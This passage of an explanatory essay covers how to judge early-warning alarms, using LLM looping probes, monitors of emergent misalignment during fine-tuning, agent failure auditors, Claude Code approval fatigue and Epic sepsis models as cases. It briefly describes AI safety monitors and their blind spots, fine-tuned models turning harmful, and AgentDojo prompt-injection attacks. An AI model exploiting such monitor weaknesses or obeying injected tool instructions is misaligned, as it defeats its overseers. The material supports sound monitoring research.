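They tried it on three open language models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. Each model gave ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. A response counted as a failure if it fell into a loop of repetitive text that lasted until the 4,096-token limit. For prompts like those used in training, the hand-checked test records contained 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral.

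De Negri and colleagues trained their linear probes to respond from 256 tokens before the onset, when the loop is not yet visible in the text. These are the results for Apertus, with the share of all loops worked out from the two columns before it:

| Alarm | AUROC | Loops flagged | Flagged loops with an early alarm | All loops with an early alarm | Median lead time (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
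| Length only | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −3,276 |
| Random | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 8% | −985 |
| Repeated phrases | 0.982 | 93% | 30% | 28% | −148 |
| Probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 66% | 172 |

(De Negri and colleagues subtract the other way round, so warnings have negative lead times in their own tables.)

The length-only rule raises an alarm on the last token of any response that reaches the limit. Every loop runs to the limit and few healthy responses do, so the rule separates finished looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. But it can never warn of a loop, because it goes off only after the loop has used all the remaining tokens. Even random alarms have an AUROC of 0.89, because looping responses are much longer than most healthy ones, which gives a random score more chances to reach a high value.

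In another test, De Negri and colleagues rearranged the probes' scores within each response. Shuffling the scores leaves the highest one, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the first alarm came before the onset in about 95% of flagged loops. When they instead erased every score except the highest, the AUROC was again unchanged, but only 1% or 2% of first alarms were early. Neither version could work as a real monitor, since shuffling moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response. But the test shows that an AUROC computed on whole responses contains no information about timing.

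The phrase-counting rule resembles the coding team's repeat alarm. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained rule warned much more often than random alarms, which is true when counting only the loops each one flagged (30% against 25%). Across all loops, though, counting repeated phrases gave early warning of 28% and random alarms of 8%, at about the same false-alarm rate. The rule is therefore somewhat useful as a warning, but the probe gave early warning of more than twice as many loops. The rule mostly flags responses that have been repetitive from the beginning, because a new loop produces no repeated text until it has gone round once.

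Results varied between models. On Llama, the probe's first alarm was early in 59% of the loops it flagged, with a median lead time of 137 tokens. On Mistral, it was early in only 26%, and the median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began. That is still better than random alarms, which flagged far fewer loops and were early in 17% of those. But on Mistral the probe is more useful for detecting loops than for predicting them. It flagged 99% of them, usually soon enough to save most of the tokens they would have used.

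The probes also gave less warning on prompts from two sources they had not been trained on, competitive programming and medical reasoning. The share of flagged loops with an early alarm fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The Apertus figure is based on only 24 loops.

The threshold may explain part of this drop. On the new prompts, only about 0.3% of healthy responses raised an alarm, far below the 5% allowed, so the threshold was stricter than intended. When De Negri and colleagues allowed alarms on only 1% of healthy responses to the familiar prompts, the early shares were 43%, 18% and 8%, close to those on the new prompts. A lower threshold for the new prompts might recover much of the early warning.

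A more serious doubt, which De Negri and colleagues acknowledge, is that the probes may partly respond to how long a response has run. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a typical healthy response would have ended. A good comparison would be a rule that raises an alarm as soon as a response is longer than 95% of healthy ones. None of their six untrained rules does this, so it isn't clear how much warning the probes add beyond a simple token count.

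### A median lead time of zero

Emergent misalignment is a failure that develops during training. A developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small, specialised dataset) with examples such as bad medical advice, and the model begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Testing for this at every stage takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write many answers and another model has to grade them.

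Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for a warning sign that takes less compute to measure. They found seven directions in each model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and gave it 115 neutral prompts. They measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction, and a statistical model used these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. The alarm went off when the prediction passed 6%. They defined the onset of misalignment as the first checkpoint at which the measured share of misaligned answers to a set of 72 questions passed 6%.

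The monitor sorted checkpoints very well. On three datasets kept out of its training, its AUROC was 0.989, and it missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints. But in the 24 training runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the onset in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps. All four early alarms came from runs on the same dataset, which contained risky financial advice.

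Nghiem and colleagues accurately state in their introduction that the monitor fires "at or before" the crossover in 20 of the 24 runs, but in 16 of those 20 it fires at the same checkpoint as the crossover. The behaviour test would already have found the problem at that checkpoint, so in those runs the alarm detects the problem without giving early warning. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the monitor as a screening tool, not a source of consistent advance warning. It can still save money, since a developer can wait for the alarm before running the full behaviour test.

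The timing is also less precise than it looks from the counts. A tie means only that both crossings happened within the same ten steps. With 72 questions, the share passes 6% at the fifth misaligned answer, so one borderline answer could move the onset to a different checkpoint.

Scoring each checkpoint separately can penalise a monitor for warning early. In the study, the monitor raised five alarms that counted as false because the model was still below 6% at the time. All five came in runs that later became dangerous, so scoring by run counts them as early warnings. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

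### Agents that notice too late

An agent might be well placed to warn of its own failure, since it has the whole history of its run. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models current in spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required web searches, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

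They recorded each run, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, they asked the model to estimate how much more of its budget (such as tokens) it would need, or to declare the task impossible. Because they asked afterwards, the estimates didn't use up any of the run's budget.

In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In every combination of model and task, estimates of the remaining budget were too low more often than too high.

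Lin and colleagues consider this too late for meaningful intervention, and it probably is too late to rescue the task. But stopping each run at the first "impossible" would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Neither result is a lead time in the strict sense, because Lin and colleagues did not mark where each run went wrong. An agent that gives up with 20% of its budget left may have made the mistake that caused the failure much earlier.

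### Measuring from the decisive error

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, avoid this problem by measuring from the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the run to succeed. They trained a small language model to audit groups of cooperating agents. After each turn, the auditor reads the log so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. It is instructed to raise an alarm only when the log already contains a decisive error, so a perfect auditor would have a lead time of zero.

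The auditor raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failing runs. The alarm came before the decisive error in 3 of these runs, at the same turn in 50, one turn later in 44 and more than one turn later in 28. The median alarm came one turn after the error. By this measure the auditor detects errors quickly but rarely predicts them, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "early failure prediction". Many of the same alarms would count as early if their timing were measured from the end of the run, as in Huang and colleagues' PrefixGuard.

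A monitor that flags almost every run will often do so before the error, for the same reason that random alarms are sometimes early. This can make larger models given the same job as the trained auditor seem to provide much more warning. When GPT-4.1 flagged a failing run, its alarm came before the decisive error 51% of the time, compared with 2% for the trained auditor. But GPT-4.1 also raised an alarm in 86% of the safe runs, compared with 2.4% for the trained auditor.

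The time a monitor takes to return a verdict also reduces the usable lead time. Zhang and colleagues timed models that took between 1 and 26 seconds per call. At the coding team's 30 seconds per step, the slowest model would use up nearly a whole step of warning. With an agent that takes a step every 10 seconds, its verdict would arrive almost three steps late. If the monitor could handle only one call at a time, it would fall further behind with every step.

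A late alarm is still useful if people can undo the damage. Zhang and colleagues rewound the flagged runs to just before the step that the auditor blamed, gave the responsible agent the auditor's diagnosis and let the run continue. Of the 163 failed runs, 107 then succeeded. They don't report how many would have succeeded if the agents had just tried again, so some of these runs may have succeeded without the alarm. The coding team could do something similar by keeping the agent's changes on a separate copy of the code until the run ends. It could then restore a deleted function at step 41 almost as easily as it could have protected it at step 39, but it couldn't undo an email the agent had already sent.

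### Longer horizons and weaker signals

Testers can look for earlier warnings in two ways, each with a drawback. The first is to keep the same alarm but lengthen the horizon, so that an alarm 60 steps before a failure also counts as correct. Sensitivity can only go up, but some of the increase is due to chance. The random alarm described above would go off within 30 steps before the onset in about 1.5% of failures, and within 60 steps in about 3%, provided the failures began late enough to have that many steps before them. With no limit on the horizon, an alarm at the first step of every run would count as a warning of every failure.

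The second way is to make the alarm go off sooner, which usually means acting on weaker evidence. On Apertus, the probe flagged 19% of tokens in the last 256 before a loop but only 6% of those further back. A lower threshold picks up more of the faint early signal, along with more healthy responses. De Negri and colleagues measured this by changing the share of healthy responses that could raise an alarm:

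| Healthy responses allowed to raise an alarm | Flagged loops with an early alarm | Median lead time (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | −38 |
| 5% | 66% | 172 |
| 10% | 75% | 253 |

Raising the permitted false alarm rate from 1% to 5% changed the typical alarm from late to early. Raising it from 5% to 10% doubled the permitted false alarms and added 81 tokens of warning. Whether the extra warning is worth the extra false alarms depends on who or what acts on the alarm. Software that automatically stops the model's output hardly needs another 81 tokens, and a person could not read the alarm in the time a model takes to write them.

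The coding team should therefore decide how it will respond to an alarm before it chooses a horizon. Its registered claim counts alarms from 1 to 30 steps before the onset, which makes sense only if software pauses the agent at each alarm. If the agent keeps working and takes 20 steps while an engineer reviews the alarm, the team should count only alarms that come more than 20 steps ahead, perhaps from 21 to 50. The alarm would then have given useful warning of one of the ten failures in the table.

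## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

Once the coding team has chosen a response, it has to set the threshold for the alarm. A threshold of 3 repeated calls in 20 would give warning of more failures than a threshold of 5, but it would also interrupt more healthy runs. The share of alarms that are correct depends on this threshold, on how rare failures are, and on how many times the software checks during a run.

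### The effect of the base rate

Suppose the team improves its alarm so that it comes before 70% of failures, never goes off late, and still goes off in 5% of healthy runs. In a month with 200 failing runs and 9,800 healthy ones, the team gets 140 true alarms and 490 false ones, so the PPV is 140 out of 630, or 22%. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

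Suppose a better model cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.2%, while the alarm keeps the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 runs, the 20 that fail now produce 14 true alarms, and the 9,980 healthy ones produce 499 false alarms. The PPV falls to 2.7% solely because failures are rarer.

An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-alarm rate, which is 14 here. At a base rate of 0.2%, an alarm raises the odds of failure from 2:998 to only 28:998. For half of all alarms to be right, the ratio would have to be 499. With a sensitivity of 70%, that requires a false-alarm rate of 0.14%.

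Even if the alarm came before all 20 failures, its PPV would still be only 3.9%. When failures are rare, a team can improve the PPV much more by reducing false alarms than by catching more failures.

A high base rate can make a weak alarm look excellent. Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. At a threshold meant to allow alerts in 10% of successful runs, 97% of its alerts came in runs that failed. But about 92% of runs failed, so random alerts would have been right about 92% of the time. The monitor raised an alert in 29% of failing runs and 8% of successful ones. With those two rates and the coding team's 2% base rate, the PPV would be 7%.

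### When an alarm is worth answering

A team should respond to an alarm when:

PPV × loss averted > cost of responding

The loss averted is the average amount a response saves when the alarm is right. If a serious failure costs $1,000 and a review prevents half of them, the loss averted is $500. Suppose a review costs $50. At the 2% base rate, about 22% of alarms are right, so reviewing an alarm saves an average of $111, which is more than the review costs. At a 0.2% base rate, it saves an average of $14, so the team loses an average of $36 per alarm. The break-even PPV is 50/500, or 10%, which this alarm reaches when about 0.8% of runs fail.

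The rule says whether to answer alarms at a given threshold, but it doesn't say which threshold is best. Suppose the team compares three, again with 200 failures among 10,000 runs:

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | Monthly saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 110 | 196 | 36% | $39,700 |
| 5% | 70% | 140 | 490 | 22% | $38,500 |
| 10% | 80% | 160 | 980 | 14% | $23,000 |

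The team should apply the rule to the alarms that a looser threshold adds, not to the average alarm. The average alarm is worth answering at all three thresholds, but loosening the threshold from 5% to 10% adds 20 true alarms and 490 false ones. Only 3.9% of the added alarms are true, so on average each saves about $20 and costs $50 to review. Going from 2% to 5% also loses a little money, because 9.3% of the added alarms are true, just below the break-even point.

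The best threshold depends on the cost of the response. If software could do an equally good review for $5, the 10% threshold would save the most.

Gao describes two ways to set a threshold. A team can subtract costs from benefits, or it can limit the false-alarm rate and catch as many failures as possible within that limit. A limit is easier to use when nobody can estimate the cost of a failure, but there is no special reason to choose a round number such as 5%.

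### Repeated checks in one run

A false-alarm rate can refer to a single check or to a whole run. If each check of a healthy run has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the run has n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten checks per run would raise an alarm in 40% of healthy runs, and twenty would raise one in 64%. With ten checks, the coding team would get about 3,900 false alarms a month instead of 490. Keeping the false-alarm rate for a whole run at 5% would require a rate of only about 0.5% for each of the ten checks.

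Checks within a run are rarely independent. Gao notes that without independence, the rate per run can be anywhere from p to n × p (capped at 100%). It is p if the same 5% of runs set off the alarm at every check, and n × p, or 50% for ten checks, if every false alarm occurs in a different run. The coding team's alarm checks the last 20 calls after every call, so successive checks share 19 calls. Its false alarms will therefore cluster in the same runs, and the formula for independent checks would overestimate how many runs they affect.

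The team can avoid the formula by recording the highest repeat count in each healthy run and choosing a threshold that only 5% of those runs reach. This works no matter how the checks depend on one another, but it assumes that future runs will be about as long as past ones. If the agent starts doing tasks that take 200 steps instead of 100, each run will have twice as many chances to raise a false alarm.

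### One sepsis model counted two ways

Tuttle and colleagues measured how much the unit of alarm matters for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston between August and October 2024, when the model scored patients without showing staff the results. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

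In the first analysis, the researchers gave each hospital stay one score. For a patient who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For every other patient, it was the highest of the whole stay. In the second analysis, they looked at each patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then repeated the second analysis with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to reduce interruptions.

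| | One score per stay | Every hourly prediction | Every hourly prediction, repeats muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% | n/a |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 | n/a |

Part of the gap arises because the first analysis uses knowledge of the future to choose which scores to count. Suppose a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday. The first analysis leaves out Monday's alert because it came more than eight hours before sepsis, while the second counts it as a false alarm.

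Short stays also make the first analysis look better. The model had little time to raise a false alarm for most patients without sepsis, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

The base rate also differs between the two analyses. A patient who develops sepsis on the first day and stays for a week has many hours of predictions that are not followed by sepsis. Because 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, later predictions were rarely followed by sepsis, and the PPV fell sharply after the first hours of the stay.

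Muting left the model with an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which then silences the alerts closer to the event. The AUROC may exaggerate the harm, since staff who saw the first alert already know about the patient. But if they dismissed that alert as false, they would get no reminder when the danger became real.

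The coding team's claim has a similar weakness because it counts only the first alarm in a run. If the alarm goes off at step 15 and the damage begins at step 60, the alarm is too early for the 30-step horizon, and a second alarm at step 45 would not count. The team could instead mute the alarm for 20 steps after it goes off and then let it go off again, but would have to include the extra alarms in its false-alarm rate.

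The gap is not always so large. At the four health systems where Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the same version of the model, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, with a 12-hour horizon. Counting every prediction also has drawbacks, because the result depends on the chosen horizon and a nurse who has just examined a patient won't spend as long on another alert an hour later. For the cost rule, the team should count whatever triggers a separate review, which for the coding team is a run, as long as an engineer reviews each run only once.

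### Good ranking with a useless threshold

A warning sign can have a high AUROC and still miss every failure at any threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low. Suppose there are 100 healthy runs and ten failing ones. Eight healthy runs score above 0.9, the other 92 score below 0.3, and all the failing runs score about 0.6. A failing run outscores a healthy one in 92% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But if at most five healthy runs may raise an alarm, the threshold has to be above 0.9, which is too high to catch any of the failing runs.

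Something similar happened to Gao's monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught four at the threshold meant for 10%. Gao tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tools return text containing an attacker's instructions. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received this text and predicted whether it would carry out the attack. The AUROC is for individual attempts, whereas a case counts as unsafe if at least one of the agent's ten attempts was unsafe.

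Two of Gao's other monitors did much better. One recognised high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at its 5% threshold. Another predicted when a model would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.935, and caught 72% of refusals. The second monitor caught a larger share at its threshold despite its lower AUROC, but this doesn't make it the better monitor, because the two had different tasks.

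Gao made a more direct comparison in an exploratory test, retraining a refusal monitor to concentrate on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the original monitor, which did worse at that threshold. The method isn't reliable, however. When Gao aimed the retraining at the 5% threshold, the share of refusals caught fell from 72% to 57%.

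Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the four benchmarks on which they tested PrefixGuard. They ranked risk using AUPRC, a measure that averages PPV over all thresholds. They then set a threshold meant to allow alerts in 10% of successful runs and recorded the first alert in each run. An alert counted as early if it came more than three steps before the end of a failing run:

| Benchmark | AUPRC | Successful runs with any alert | Failing runs with an early alert |
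|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.900 | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with tools) | 0.696 | 8.9% | 19.2% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.557 | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.533 | 10.5% | 3.9% |

The monitor has by far its best AUPRC on WebArena, but also its fewest early alerts. The AUPRC is high partly because WebArena runs are short and most fail. Random scores would get 0.36 there, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 on the other benchmarks. On SkillsBench, the monitor raised an alert in 95% of failing runs, but almost always in the last few steps.

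Even the better results would be hard to use when failures are rare. On τ²-Bench, failing runs triggered an early alert only about twice as often as successful runs triggered an alert. At those rates, if 2% of its runs failed, the coding team would get about 23 false alarms for each early warning of a real failure.

A looser threshold would not fix this. On TerminalBench, Huang and colleagues also tried limits of 5% and 20%. As the limit rose, the share of failing runs with an early alert went from 8% to 18% to 34%, and the share of successful runs with an alert went from 5% to 10% to 20%. At each limit, the early-warning rate was about 1.7 times the false-alarm rate.

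### How many healthy runs a threshold needs

A threshold chosen on a few healthy runs may allow far more false alarms than intended. Gao gives the minimum number of runs needed to limit this risk. Suppose a team sets its threshold at the highest score among m independent healthy runs. If more than 5% of future healthy runs would exceed that threshold, all m runs must have come from the lower-scoring 95%, and the chance of that is at most 0.95ᵐ. This chance first falls below 5% at m = 59, so the team needs at least 59 runs to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%.

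A 10% limit requires at least 29 healthy runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 299. The coding team would need a 0.14% limit when failures are very rare, which requires about 2,100 runs. With only the minimum number of runs, the threshold has to be at the highest healthy score, where it may catch few failures or none. More healthy runs allow a lower threshold with the same confidence.

Gao's test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of browser tasks, had only 23 independent healthy units for choosing a threshold. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but no threshold qualified at either 5% or 10%, so the procedure raised no alarms. Gao points out that the resulting false-alarm rate of zero was not a success.

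Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent runs. The coding team has 9,800 healthy runs a month, which is plenty if the tasks are all different. If the runs came from 40 tasks that the agent repeats every night, the team would have closer to 40 independent runs, fewer than the 59 it needs.

### When the threshold stops fitting

The minimum of 59 applies only if future runs resemble those used to set the threshold. For the AgentDojo test, Gao had 100 healthy units and set the 10% threshold at the fifth-highest score, so only four exceeded it. On new cases, three monitors raised false alarms 18.7% to 20% of the time. Gao calculated that if the new cases had resembled the old ones, the chance of a false-alarm count at least as high as the lowest of the three would have been about 0.2%. The new cases evidently differed from the old ones, and a wider safety margin for small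 samples does not protect against that.

A threshold set on one model can produce many false alarms on another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn what an agent's healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run differs from them. When the main monitor was set up on runs by Qwen 2.5 and then used on Llama 3.1, with the same kinds of task and tools, it raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.527. After Dubey set it up again on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.885. A team that replaces its agent's model should expect to set its thresholds again, even if the tasks stay the same.

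A monitor's ranking can also transfer to new data better than its threshold does. Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 on runs that another research group had collected. But at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would catch. Most of those failures ended within three steps of starting, so the monitor had little time to accumulate evidence.

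Some failures can be found without a threshold. Dubey also wrote checks that use the agent's tool results to recompute a total it has reported. On the same runs, these checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On later runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. By the reasoning behind the minimum of 59, zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%. The checks work only after the agent has reported its total, so they detect the error instead of predicting it.

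A single threshold may fit some groups much better than others. In the Boston hospitals, the sepsis model raised false alerts for 0.8% of patients under 34 and 32% of patients over 69. The PPV was higher for the younger patients (23% vs. 14%), although sepsis was a tenth as common among them. But the model caught only 35% of their cases, compared with 67% among the older patients. The coding team might see similar differences between small bug fixes and database migrations. It could set a separate threshold for each, but would need enough healthy runs of each kind.

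The number of alerts can also rise when the threshold stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Within about three weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 43% more alerts a day, although they had 35% fewer patients. Many of the additional alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But staff still had to deal with them, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

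### Alert fatigue

People may pay less attention to alerts as they receive more of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The cost rule assumes that a reviewer will notice a failure when an alarm is correct, so fatigue reduces the value of every alarm.

The best evidence on how alert fatigue happens comes from hospitals and clinics. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

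The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to six newly introduced reminders. This suggests that too many alerts at once, and too many repeats, matter more than a slow loss of interest. However, clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways, and earlier studies disagreed. In one study Ancker and colleagues cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A review they also cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

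Timing and relevance affect attention too. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, reports that staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. One participant felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. A survey of fatigue would count that person as unaffected, even though the alerts weren't helping. Self-reports in general have this weakness, including those in a British study described in the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026). Nurses in that study who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than ten.

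The same problem occurs with AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command or change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

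A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. According to Hyrax's account of Anthropic's results, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (14%). The share they stopped fell sharply, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with the classifier. A fair comparison also has to include how many safe commands each one stopped.

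Very large systems need alarm rates far below 5%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and sent about 1,000 moderately serious alerts to human reviewers, or roughly seven a day. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests. At a 5% alarm rate, ten million runs would have produced 500,000 alerts.

The coding team can include fatigue in its cost rule. At the 2% base rate, each alarm saves $111 on average if engineers review every alarm carefully, and each review costs $50. Reviews cost more than they save if tired engineers recognise fewer than about 45% of the failures they would have recognised when fresh. The team can measure the effect of fatigue by occasionally adding a run with a known failure to the review queue and recording how often the engineers find it.

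## Testing the sign on events that have not yet happened

So far, everything the coding team knows about its alarm comes from runs whose outcomes were already recorded. In a prospective test, the team sets the sign, the threshold and the analysis before the runs happen, then applies them without changing them. The team planned such a test when it registered its claim about next month's runs.

### What a prospective test rules out

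A prospective test prevents several errors that spoil tests on old records. At step 28 of a live run, step 29 doesn't exist yet, so information from later steps can't leak into the score. The team also can't tune its threshold on failures that haven't happened. The monitor has to compute the score from the data it has received so far, even if some entries are late or missing, whereas a replay of old logs might use an error message that arrived a minute after the agent had moved on.

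Testing on future events doesn't solve every problem. An alarm that mostly responds to hard tasks will still do so in future runs, so the team still needs its comparator. Engineers who examine suspicious runs more closely will still find more failures in them. Success with one agent may not carry over to another, and even an excellent result doesn't show that anyone can prevent failures by acting on the alarm.

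Prospective tests are uncommon even in medicine. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and counted three as prospective, although its table lists four. The average AUROC was 0.913, but the review estimates that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983. Fourteen of the studies used public datasets, and several of those used the same intensive care records, so the review contains fewer than 34 independent results.

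### Running the test

The coding team's test has six steps:

1. Freeze the sign, the threshold and the analysis, including the date on which the test ends. If the team instead checked its results at five evenly spaced points and stopped as soon as they looked significant at the 5% level, a useless sign would pass about 14% of the time.
2. Run silently, which means computing the alarm after every tool call without showing it to anyone. If an engineer saw an alarm at step 28 and stopped the run, the failure would never happen and a correct alarm would look false.
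3. Log every alarm with the time at which it became available, along with the score behind it. The log should also record when the monitor was down, because failures during those hours count as missed.
4. Have people who cannot see the alarms label the outcomes.
5. Publish the result, whatever it is, including a result of "too few failures to tell".
6. Repeat the test on another agent or at another company.

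Running the alarm silently can cost money, because the team lets failures happen that the alarm might have prevented. Under the earlier cost assumptions, an alarm with 70% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate saves $38,500 a month, so a silent month costs about that much if the alarm is as good as the team hopes. If the alarm is no better than chance, a silent month avoids roughly $20,000 of wasted reviews.

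Dutta and colleagues followed most of these steps when they tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in and around Boston. The hospital group trained the model on visits from the first five months of 2023. Between March and August 2024, the software stored the model's scores where staff would not see them. Nobody changed the model during that time, and its performance did not decline from week to week. A computer applied the definitions of sepsis to every visit in the same way, so no reviewer's suspicion could influence the labels. The researchers chose their threshold from the test data, using a rule they had set beforehand. With 5,832 cases of sepsis, this can have inflated the result only slightly.

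*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a test whose threshold and targets were fixed before it began. Clinicians at a hospital in Utah wanted an alert that caught 80% of severe sepsis cases in the emergency department with fewer than 15 false alarms a day. The hospital chose the alert's threshold using records from 2006 to 2008. Over the next 15 months, the alert caught 269 of 352 cases, or 76.4%, with about 10 false alarms a day.

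The alert therefore narrowly missed its sensitivity target. With 352 cases, chance could move the figure by about 4 points either way, so the true sensitivity may have been 80%. Brown and colleagues report that a lower threshold would have caught 80.1% of cases with 12 false alarms a day, and conclude that the alert can meet both goals. But they found that threshold in the test data, so it is a hypothesis that still has to be tested on new data.

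The hospital could also compare the model with its triage nurses, who were screening the same patients for sepsis. At a threshold that matched the nurses' false-alarm rate, the model detected 70% of cases and the nurses detected 54%, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

The alerts in Utah were live, however, and went to the nurse in charge. Partway through, the hospital delayed them from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival because clinicians distrusted alerts that came without laboratory results. Reviewers also looked for sepsis only among patients who went directly to intensive care, so if an alert made that admission more likely, it also made a case of sepsis more likely to be counted.

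### Epic's two sepsis models

Epic's first sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when several outside tests gave poor results. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays and reports an AUROC of 0.63, well below the developer's figure. At the alert threshold, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

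Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Tuttle and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from outside tests of the first version. The 0.83 came from a test that also relied on diagnosis codes, and the 0.47 came from Kamran and colleagues, who counted only predictions made before staff began to act.

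Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. They counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within six hours, and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was zero, and half of the alerts came after onset.

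Even 14.7% is too high, because it counts as healthy 1,703 patients who had sepsis and an alert, but not within the six-hour window. If we include them as sepsis cases, the alert gave timely warning of 550 out of 5,433, or 10%.

Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated random alerts with almost the same false-alarm rate, and these caught 1.3% of cases. The real alert caught more than eleven times as many, though they call it only marginally better. The model evidently detected sepsis better than chance, but too late and in too few patients to help much.

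This was an external test, not a prospective one, because Ostermayer and colleagues designed the analysis after the year's data existed. It still had some of the protection of a prospective test, because Epic had already fixed the model and recommended the threshold, and the software had issued its alerts in real time. Nobody could have tuned the model or the threshold to these patients.

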